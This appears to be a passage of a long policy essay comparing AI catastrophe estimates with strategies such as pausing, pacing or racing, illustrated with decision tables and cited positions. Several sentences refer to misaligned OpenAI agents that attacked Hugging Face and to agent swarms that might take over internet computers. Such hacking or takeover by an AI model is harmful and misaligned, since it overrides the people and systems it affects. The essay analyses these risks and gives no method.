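In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the views behind its plans for AI. He put the probability of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more "with moderate robustness", and at 1% or more "with high robustness". By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. These figures are for the arrival of the technology, so the risk of catastrophe also depends on how likely the technology is to cause one once it arrives. If that chance is one in ten, the 10% figure implies a risk of at least 1%. The following year 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, estimated a 1–10% risk of "a severe, even existential catastrophe" from machine intelligence within 100 years.

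A lower bound on the risk is enough for a decision that depends only on whether the risk exceeds some level. Suppose a $1 billion research programme would remove a thousandth of the risk of extinction, whatever that risk is. If the risk is 1%, the programme saves 80,000 people on average, at $12,500 each. If the risk is 10%, it saves 800,000, at $1,250 each. A donor willing to pay $12,500 to save a life can fund the programme without deciding between 1% and 10%, and needs to defend only the lower figure to sceptics.

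The donor still has to believe that the programme works, that nobody else would have paid for it, and that the money would not do more good elsewhere. A floor on the probability of catastrophe supports none of these claims. It is also a poor guide to how much to spend, since in this example the programme is ten times as valuable at a probability of 10% as at 1%.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI complained in 2021 that readers who see only a lower bound never learn what the writer believes, and remember the lowest figure. He accepted that a lower bound is easier to defend and may justify the action the writer proposes, but he thought writers in the effective altruism movement had repeatedly understated the risk in public. In 2017 he had concluded from private correspondence that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss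 of future value from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. If so, the 80,000 Hours range left out the view of most specialists. Bensinger added that if AI is hard to forecast, the range should have been wider rather than lower.

One commenter offered to bet against the 80% figure, and Carlsmith said it conflicted with what he had heard from researchers outside MIRI. Carlsmith agreed that a cautious planner should concentrate on the higher estimates, but he wanted to keep that separate from anyone's best guess, because people can also exaggerate for the sake of caution. Bensinger's main complaint holds even if he was wrong about the 80%, and it also applies to Hubinger's "above 10%".

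### Many partial measures

In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, considered the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", and gave 1–40% as an example. He recommended an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, because many technical and political measures would each help a little and a good number would be easy. These measures included ways to slow the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

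MacAskill's range runs from 1% to 40%, a 66-fold difference in odds, so his strategy does not depend on a precise estimate. It depends far more on whether the measures work. If five measures each removed a tenth of the remaining risk, together they would cut a 20% risk to about 12% and a 95% risk to about 56%. A pessimist who believed the measures would work this well would have even more reason to try them all. Yudkowsky and Soares put a ban first because they doubt that such measures would work against a superintelligence, and that doubt is also a large part of why they are so pessimistic.

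Bentham's Bulldog, who agrees with MacAskill, links strategy to the estimate. He thinks that someone who expects everyone to die will see a ban as the only thing worth attempting, while he considers alignment research hugely important. Many readers probably do react this way. But someone could also put the risk at 20% and think that only a ban would reduce it.

MacAskill also wants measures that do not worsen other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power. This rules out some options. For example, putting all frontier development into one government project might make it easier to slow down, but would also make it easier for whoever controls the government to stay in power. Choosing measures therefore requires comparing the two dangers, and an estimate of the risk of AI takeover covers only one of them.

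His advice is least helpful when measures compete. A legislature may pass only one AI law in a decade, and a researcher can work on only a few problems. "Most of them" is good advice while easy gains remain, but it does not help a legislature decide whether its one law should require safety tests or limit computing power.

### Building frontier AI carefully

Anthropic builds a technology that it fears, and its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defended this by arguing that safety researchers need the most capable models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge them. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will have to demonstrate it, probably by experimenting on them. Anthropic acknowledged that this research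 could speed up the technology it was meant to make safe. The company had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

The company gave no probability of catastrophe. It described three kinds of scenario and a role for itself in each.

| Scenario | How hard safety is | Anthropic's role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses and help with misuse and social disruption |
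| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system more capable than humans | Gather evidence of this and persuade the world to stop |

How well this strategy suits a moderate estimate depends on which scenarios the risk comes from. Suppose someone assigns a 60% probability to the optimistic scenario, which carries no risk, 30% to the intermediate one, which carries a 30% risk, and 10% to the pessimistic one, in which catastrophe is certain. The total risk is 19%, and more than half of it comes from the scenario in which better safety methods are useless. Someone who assigns 50% each to the optimistic scenario and an intermediate one with a 38% risk also gets a total of 19%, but research could reduce all of that risk.

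Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Its strategy for the pessimistic scenario therefore relies on finding evidence of it early enough and being willing to act on that evidence, even if doing so badly harms the company.

### The same number, a different pace

Dario Amodei's estimate has barely changed since 2023, when Fortune (2023) quoted him as putting the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", and said he hated the term p(doom). A summary of a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), reports that in June he repeated a range of 10–25%, this time for the collapse of civilisation, and argued that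 Anthropic lowers the risk more than it raises it.

His view of slowing down changed much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

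Two other things persuaded him. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the research. He also feared that within 6–12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over a large share of the computers on the internet. All of this could justify a change of policy without a change in his 25% estimate, because he had come to believe that waiting would lower the risk a lot.

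He proposed "pacing" AI development, which he distinguished from halting it. His plan had three parts: independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the rate of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for others.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains more fully why Anthropic exists. He thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends heavily on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that good choices can make it "very small". Anthropic is supposed to improve other companies' choices through a "Race to the Top", in which they copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. For example, Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a particular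 practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become more interested in it. He admits that the strategy works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

He still calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the whole strategy depends on this belief in safe development, which he does not share. He thinks that even the best practices in this race are badly inadequate.

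The second essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lotz (2026) reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

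Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and models the effects of policies, gave a much smaller figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

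| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 14 days before using each new model to improve AI | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Wait 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60–90 days. The figures above assume that the waits stay in force throughout the period of rapid progress, and Lifland stresses that the figures are very uncertain. Amodei and Lifland could both be right about the six weeks, because a delay can use up much of one company's lead and still give the world only a few extra days. Anthropic also wanted the time for security and alignment work, and the model does not measure how much safer that work will make the next system.

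### When staying in the race pays

A 15–25% risk can be a reason for one company not to stop alone. Roger Dearnaley argued this in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026). Suppose Amodei thinks that superintelligence has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only about a 60% chance if a competitor does. If somebody is going to build it quickly anyway, Anthropic should not leave it to others.

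But staying does not guarantee that Anthropic gets there first. If its chance of being first is *w*, the chance of a good outcome is 0.8*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*), or 0.6 + 0.2*w*. If leaving would not change the others' chance of success, staying is better for any *w* above zero. If leaving would ease the competition enough to raise that chance from 60% to 65%, staying is better only when *w* is above 25%. The decision therefore depends as much on how one company's departure would affect the race as on the difference between 80% and 60%.

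Amodei himself says that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic could come second and still do good if it raised its competitors' standards, but it could also do harm if it mainly made them faster.

An individual's decision to work there involves further premises. Carlsmith explained his own decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), shortly before he joined the company to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how it should behave. He thought this might be the best way for him to help. He acknowledged the important objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey such a document, so improving its contents might do little. He expected the contents to matter anyway, partly because an AI might cause a disaster by following badly written instructions.

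Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He did not consider this question "a decisive crux", because one person can do good inside an organisation that does harm. His case is easier to defend than Amodei's in one respect, since he needs to be right only about the effect of his own work.

He was also substantially more worried about misalignment than he believed was typical at Anthropic, and thought he would probably push harder for regulation. People can therefore support the same strategy with different estimates. To protect his judgement, he agreed with the company that he could write freely about AI outside his own work there, and planned to stay financially able to leave.

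Carlsmith sees his choice as compatible with slowing AI down. He considers what he calls capability restraint extremely important, but wants other people to learn how to make AI safe, since most versions of a pause are meant to buy time for that work. After joining, he wrote an essay on restraint, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He also thinks that AI companies can promote restraint themselves, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

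### Pausing now

Geoffrey Irving gives a higher estimate than Amodei and reaches the opposite conclusion about a pause. He worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (Irving, 2026), he estimates a roughly 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, and expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome.

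He uses the 50% to express that several fundamental disagreements about AI remain open, and does not claim that it is precise. He does not expect anyone to settle these disagreements before it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now. Disagreement alone does not justify 50%, but the argument for a pause would be almost as strong at 20%, as long as the disagreements were equally hard to settle and a mistake equally hard to reverse.

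In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in June 2026, Irving told Tom Reed why he does not trust the companies' plans. The main developers all intend to train good character into their models, use AI to help supervise AI, and monitor the results closely. He thinks this could work, but all the evidence comes from systems still below human level in important respects, and he expects a "phase shift" when models surpass the people supervising them.

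His example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Its developers had trained it fairly successfully not to make racist statements when it answered factual questions. When they taught it to write poetry, it still behaved on factual questions but readily wrote horribly racist poems. They could notice and correct this, but if a superintelligence behaved well in training and badly in a new situation, people might not get the chance to correct it.

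Irving and Amodei have disagreed about this since 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. As Irving remembers it, Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving accepts that more capable models may generalise better, but thinks developers rely on this too much. They still disagree after years of evidence from increasingly capable models, which somewhat supports Irving's claim that the question will stay open until superintelligence arrives.

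A pause also has to be achievable and affordable. Irving told Reed that it might take the agreement of fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and national leaders. He expects little economic harm, because people have barely learned to use existing models. He thinks the economy could keep gaining from them for as long as ten years if all new training stopped. He grants that better models would do more, but he would rather have time to make them safe. He thinks even a pause of a few months could help, because developers could move staff to safety work and use safer algorithms that run two to ten times more slowly.

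The number of people who must agree does not reliably show how hard it is to reach agreement, since two leaders can fail to sign a treaty for decades. Irving himself said company heads are willing to slow down only if others do. His claim about the economy is stronger because businesses take years to adopt new technology, but it does not cover medical discoveries that might need better models.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) considers the harm from over-regulating AI "minuscule" compared with the harm from under-regulating it. She also thinks the world is unlikely to accidentally stop AI for a very long time. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they never get warm again.

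wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, takes the opposite view of both points. The author argues that rapid progress depends on enormous investment, that investors would leave during a pause, and that the momentum would be hard to recover. In that case a pause might mean never building superintelligence, which the author considers worse than a moderate existential risk. Grace is more persuasive about a pause of a year or two, since the knowledge and most of the chips would still exist. A pause of several decades is harder to predict, and wolajacy's argument that investment may not return is more plausible there.

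### The premises that separate the strategies

Lifland and Amodei disagree about strategy, but the difference between their estimates explains little of that disagreement. Bentham's Bulldog reported in 2025 that Lifland's p(doom) was about one in three, and Amodei's is 25%. These are odds of about 1 to 2 and 1 to 3, so fairly weak evidence could move either man to the other's figure. Yet Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China, while Amodei calls a pause undesirable.

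Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that American models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the United States could gain much of the time it needs by slowing down unilaterally. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so will probably require an agreement with China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

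People with similar estimates can also have different motives. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, has put the risk at up to 20%. After releasing Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good, and that if it was not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", as Axios reported. Amodei does not give this reason for going ahead, and alignment research would not address it.

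Whether someone should support a pause can depend more on whether they expect it to hold than on how high they think the risk is. Suppose the risk is 25% if developers continue at their present pace, and an attempted pause would lower it to 15% if everyone complied but raise it to 35% if only the careful developers stopped. Ignoring the downsides of delay, the attempt is worth making if the chance that everyone complies is above 50%, since at 50% the risk is the same as without a pause (0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 35% = 25%). Someone who agrees with Irving that a few leaders could arrange a pause should support the attempt, and someone who thinks Chinese developers would carry on regardless should oppose it. Doubling all three risks, to 50%, 30% and 70%, would leave the 50% threshold unchanged.

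## The charge that a moderate estimate calls for other priorities

Many supporters of a pause think that people with moderate estimates already believe enough to join them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person believes that AI has at least a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.
2. Nobody may impose so large a risk on people who have not consented to it.
3. Stopping or slowing AI development would reduce the risk substantially.
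4. The costs of stopping or slowing are smaller than the benefit.
5. Therefore the person should put stopping ahead of building AI, and ahead of most technical safety research.

Different writers make different parts of this charge. Häggström argues from consent. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt because they do not expect technical research to succeed in time. Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors can best reduce existential risk, favours funding campaigns for a pause over technical research. In their 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accuse people of deceiving the public if they think AI development should stop but publicly ask for something milder.

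Someone could accept all four premises and still choose technical research. Premises 1 and 2 imply that people must not build dangerous AI, but they do not determine what a university researcher should work on. Premises 1, 3 and 4 make a pause valuable without showing that campaigning for one is the best use of anybody's time. Suppose a team of campaigners has a 1-in-1,000 chance of bringing about a treaty that removes ten percentage points of risk. On average it removes 0.01 points, so a research team that is sure to remove 0.02 points does twice as much good. Dickens's conclusion also depends on the claim that the next campaigner, or the next dollar spent on campaigning, achieves more than the next researcher. Many leaders in the field would agree with that claim, since those at the Summit on Existential Security ranked advocacy far above technical research when asked what most needed resources.

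### Consent

The taxi driver in Häggström's example at least asks the passengers before trying to jump the drawbridge. Häggström complains that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might endanger.

People impose small risks on each other all the time, as every driver does on pedestrians, so premise 2 is plausible only for risks above some size. Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade is far above any reasonable limit. It comes to about 1% a year, so if Hubinger is right, AI more than doubles the average person's risk of dying in a given year, which is otherwise about 0.76%.

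The medical rule of informed consent does not transfer easily to such cases. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who pointed out that if every affected person had a veto, nobody could carry out any large engineering project. Without a veto, people cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks "informed consent" is then the wrong term. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for collective consent, through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. He wrote in August 2025 that nothing like this existed.

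*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that AI became an election issue in the United States in 2026, but largely because of data centres. Even a clear vote on AI risk would have represented only Americans, who are about 4% of the people in danger.

Polls are a poor substitute for a vote, but they make it hard to argue that the public has tacitly agreed. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A year earlier, most of the 2,000 adults surveyed for the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) did not support developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion,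 but its results are consistent with the other poll.

People who favour building superintelligence can reply that patients with fatal diseases have not consented to wait longer for a cure either. Most people, however, think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue them. A patient may accept a dangerous treatment for their own illness, but a superintelligence would endanger everyone else too. Häggström therefore thinks developers must show that the risk is small before they release a system. This seems right as a rule about the burden of proof.

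However, the premise about consent also applies to people with low estimates. A developer who put the risk at 1% would still be imposing an expected 80 million deaths on people who had not been asked. The premise is also harder to apply to someone who believes their work lowers a risk that others have created. If the risk is 25% without a careful company and 20% with it, its staff will say they are protecting the public, and critics will say they are helping to impose the 20%. Who is right depends on what would happen if the company stopped.

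### Whether stopping would lower the risk

The most common reply to premise 3 is that somebody else would build superintelligence anyway. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury making this argument: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Häggström answers that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American leaders to destroy the world. That is a fair point about motives, but two governments that both want to survive may still race if each fears that the other will win.

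Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Whether AI developers are in one depends partly on how high the risk is.

Suppose A and B each decide whether to race or hold back. A catastrophe is worth 0 to A. If the world survives, being the sole leader is worth 1 to A, coming second is worth 0.5, and a shared lead or an equal chance of coming first or second is worth 0.75. The table gives A's expected value, which is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of A's position.

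| Choices | High estimate: risk | Value to A | Moderate estimate: risk | Value to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10% | 0.68 | 2.5% | 0.73 |
| Only A races | 40% | 0.60 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Only B races | 40% | 0.30 | 10% | 0.45 |
| Both race | 80% | 0.15 | 20% | 0.60 |

A should hold back whatever B does under the high estimate, but should race whatever B does under the moderate one, even though both sides would do better if both held back (0.73) than if both raced (0.60). Only the moderate estimate produces a prisoner's dilemma. The race argument is therefore stronger for people with moderate estimates than for pessimists, which helps explain why it can seem obvious to the first group and absurd to the second. But people in a prisoner's dilemma have good reason to seek an agreement they can enforce, so the argument doesn't support racing without trying to reach one.

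These values are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. He argues that people do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

Developers increasingly say they want to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that on 12 September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei's call for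 a slower pace.

AI leaders' support for a slowdown does not guarantee an international agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Amodei and Hassabis had already favoured a slower pace at the World Economic Forum early in the year, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), an expert said that one could be harder to reach than the Cold War nuclear arms treaties. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China called the American proposal a "Cold War tactic". This suggests that a Chinese government would want proof that a slowdown did not simply preserve an American lead, but it does not show that China would refuse one that applied equally to both countries.

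Some people's estimates imply that a slowdown would help. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who attaches that condition presumably expects a slowdown to lower the risk. They cannot reject premise 3 altogether, though they may still think a slowdown is unlikely.

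### One company's restraint and a treaty's weak point

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower in a race to develop AI. In its main version, even a pause by the leader alone helps a great deal, which counts against the related reply that restraint by one developer achieves little. The columns differ in how long "takeoff", the period of extremely fast progress, would last at full speed.

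| Probability of global catastrophe | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader alone pauses and works on safety | 29% | 49% |
| Both sides keep to a 24-month pause | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both sides keep to a 36-month pause | 2.3% | 10.3% |

In this model, the leader can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. By Amodei's estimates, the United States might be just far enough ahead to do the same, but a single company would not be. The table also starts from a very high risk, and the same proportions may not hold for someone who starts at 20%. The table is still evidence against the claim that holding back alone must be useless. Companies can also pause for their own reasons, as OpenAI did with its model training after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

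A treaty might fail even if both sides comply at first. In the version of the model with an 18-month takeoff, growth in computing power shortens the "catch-up time" from 12 months at the start of a pause to about 5.7 months after two years of compliance. A shorter catch-up time gives the other side less warning if somebody cheats. The last review date the model can support is at about month 19, before a 24-month pause would end. Matching safety research would move that date to about month 25. If this is roughly right, a treaty that limits training but lets everyone keep adding chips gets weaker every month. Supporters of a pause therefore have a reason to limit the growth of computing power too, which makes the treaty harder to negotiate.

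### What a pause would cost

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on training frontier models at a DealBook event in November 2026. Max Hodak, a founder of the brain-implant companies Neuralink and Science Corporation, replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026).

How much surveillance a ban needs depends on how much hardware it takes to train a dangerous model. As long as training requires tens of thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can watch data centres and chip factories and leave ordinary computers alone. If better algorithms eventually let someone train such a model on a few machines, inspectors would have to watch far more people. Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a pause of a year or two, but strong against one that lasts for decades while research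 on algorithms continues.

Even data centres may be hard to police. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the industry's reliance on massive computing infrastructure as a complication for monitoring or enforcing a slowdown. Soares sees the same reliance as an advantage. Both can be true, because inspectors may find a data centre easily but still not know what its chips are doing.

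A slowdown could also concentrate power. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who proposes that the company with the best model should let everybody else use it but should not use it for frontier AI research itself. Howard says this would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power and "by definition" stop the frontier from advancing. His proposal would not stop the frontier from advancing, because the company in second place could use the best model to build a better one. But his concern about power applies to any pause that freezes the current ranking, since the company or country in front could keep its advantage for years. A treaty could reduce this problem by giving other countries access to existing models.

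Delayed medicine is the harm from a pause that matters most to people now alive, and Bostrom's argument about it depends on how much a delay lowers the risk. A pause need not stop all medical AI, however. Newport argues that the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety limits. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop working on these and lose almost none of their expected revenue. If so, premise 4 is easy to defend. But an agent that automates AI research does not need hacking tools, so a ban on Newport's class would do little to prevent recursive self-improvement. A ban broad enough to prevent it would cost much more.

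People inside companies and governments have another reason to ask for less: they may lose influence if they sound extreme. A researcher who leaves in protest can no longer change what the company does. Leahy and Alfour answer that if everybody keeps quiet for this reason, the public and politicians never learn how worried the experts are. By late 2026 the fear of losing influence was a weaker excuse, because more than a thousand people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* while working at the companies it concerned, and the heads of those companies had later called for a slower pace too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. But the signatories asked only for the option to slow down, so their example shows little about what would happen to an employee who publicly demanded a stop.

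### Why 10% and 80% justify different rules

Someone who puts p(doom) at 10% and someone who puts it at 80% may reasonably want different laws, even if they agree about what each law would achieve. Yet campaigners often treat everyone whose estimate is above a few percent as an ally.

Suppose a licensing system would halve the risk and reduce the future's value by 2%, while a strict ban would cut the risk by 90% but reduce the future's value by 20%, because it would last a long time and require intrusive enforcement. If a future without catastrophe or regulation is worth 100, the delay rule gives these expected values.

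| Policy | Risk now 10% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 90 | 20 |
| Licensing | 93 | 59 |
| Strict ban | 79 | 74 |

The person at 10% likes licensing best and prefers no regulation to a ban, while the person at 80% likes the ban best. They can campaign together for licensing if a ban is unachievable, but they will become opponents if a ban is a serious possibility, or if the person at 80% thinks a licensing law would make politicians feel that they had dealt with the problem. With these figures, the ban becomes preferable to licensing at a risk of 44%, so people with moderate estimates on either side of that figure may also disagree with each other.

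A high estimate does lead some writers to this ranking. In a January essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), one writer thinks human extinction or disempowerment could be more likely than not, and calls for an international ban on more powerful AI before anything else. The writer grants that other measures might reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

The two camps could still agree, depending on how they read the phrase "acceptable level". In the example, the person whose estimate is 10% expects a risk of 5% under licensing and 1% under the ban. If that person also accepts Aaronson's limit, that nobody may impose a risk of more than 2% on others, they must reject licensing however good its expected value is. People at 10% are natural allies of people at 80% if they accept premise 2 as a strict limit, but often are not if they compare policies by expected value.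 Someone's p(doom) is therefore a poor guide to whether they would support a ban.

### The case for speed at 10%

A few people with moderate estimates draw the opposite conclusion and want AI to arrive sooner. Their reasoning is partly sound, because if AI will probably go well, waiting probably postpones something good. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 80%, a delay that loses 1% of the future's value is worthwhile if it lowers that probability by 0.2 percentage points, a four-hundredth of the total risk. Someone at 10% needs it to remove 0.9 points, about an eleventh of the total, because they expect to lose more by waiting.

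But this only raises the standard a pause must meet. A year's pause that cut the risk from 10% to 8% would easily meet it. To defend moving quickly at a 10% risk, someone has to argue that the extra time would achieve very little, that delay is unusually harmful, or that only people now alive count. Aaronson also appeals to AI's benefits, but his reasoning does not support moving quickly at a 10% risk, because his own limit is 2%.

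### People who give the odds and keep building

Newport makes a different charge, which does not depend on whether the odds are correct. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent. But he thinks that people who say they may be building something that will kill everyone, and keep building it, are either reckless or frightening the public with a claim they consider false.

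This is a serious charge, because people are responsible for the risks they believe they are taking. Someone who pulls the trigger on a stranger, believing the gun is loaded, has done something terrible even if it is empty. Newport also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, who wrote that more senior staff generally worry more, so they can't claim they were unaware of the risk. The attitude isn't limited to Anthropic. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

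But it is not always wrong to give odds of a catastrophe and keep working. A surgeon can say that an operation has a 10% chance of killing the patient and still be right to operate, if the patient agrees and is likelier to die without it. AI developers are in a very different position because the public has not agreed to the risk, and people dispute whether a catastrophe is likelier without them. Hubinger and Nanda work on making AI safe, and might believe that the danger would be greater if they left. Newport says the Anthropic staff declared that they had no interest in stopping, but the posts he quotes contain no such declaration. His charge is weaker against an employee who sincerely thinks their work reduces the risk, and has good evidence for that, than against one who thinks their work adds to it.

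Howard makes a similar complaint, though he does not want to slow down recursive self-improvement at all. He says that a company that does want to slow it down should not do what Anthropic does and use its best model to advance the frontier.

### Inconsistency and other explanations

A gap between someone's estimate and their conduct can have several causes, and only some show that the person's beliefs are inconsistent. Häggström lists four likely reasons why AI companies continue, each of which implies a different fault: they think somebody else will build the technology if they do not, each thinks it is important to build it before its rivals do, they are confident that they can handle alignment, and they face strong commercial incentives.

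Confidence in one's own ability is the clearest source of inconsistency. A manager who tells the public that the risk is 20% but plans the company's work as though alignment is almost certain to succeed is using two different estimates, and should change one of them when shown the contradiction. An employee who accepts every premise of the argument for stopping but denies the conclusion without giving a reason is inconsistent in the same way.

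Weakness of will is different. Someone may agree that they ought to resign, plan to do it next month, and stay for years because they like their colleagues and the work. Their beliefs are consistent, and they know they are not acting on them. A better argument for resigning will not help much, since they already agree that they should.

A person can coherently think that a pause would be best for the world and still choose to continue out of self-interest. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points out that technology executives are becoming extremely rich while they warn of an apocalypse, and argues that the warnings distract people from harms such as data centres and AI weapons. The money is a good reason to doubt what executives say about their motives, but it is weaker evidence about the risk itself, since retired and academic researchers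 with no shares to sell have given similar estimates.

In a coordination failure, everyone can want everyone to stop, yet no one has a good reason to stop alone. The moderate column of the race table shows how this can happen without anyone being weak or greedy. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even after its leaders have asked for one. Häggström compares racing because others will race to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, and warns that explaining such behaviour does not excuse it. He is right that developers who cite the race should at least try to end it.

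A conditional promise can help separate these explanations. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and DeepSeek pledge to walk out once enough others have made the same pledge. Researchers who stay only because they fear acting alone would have little reason to refuse. Those who stay for the salary would still refuse, as would those who think a pause would not lower the risk, so a refusal proves nothing unless the person's reasons are known. The proposal also leaves open whether Chinese researchers could take part.

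### Whether worried people want to slow down

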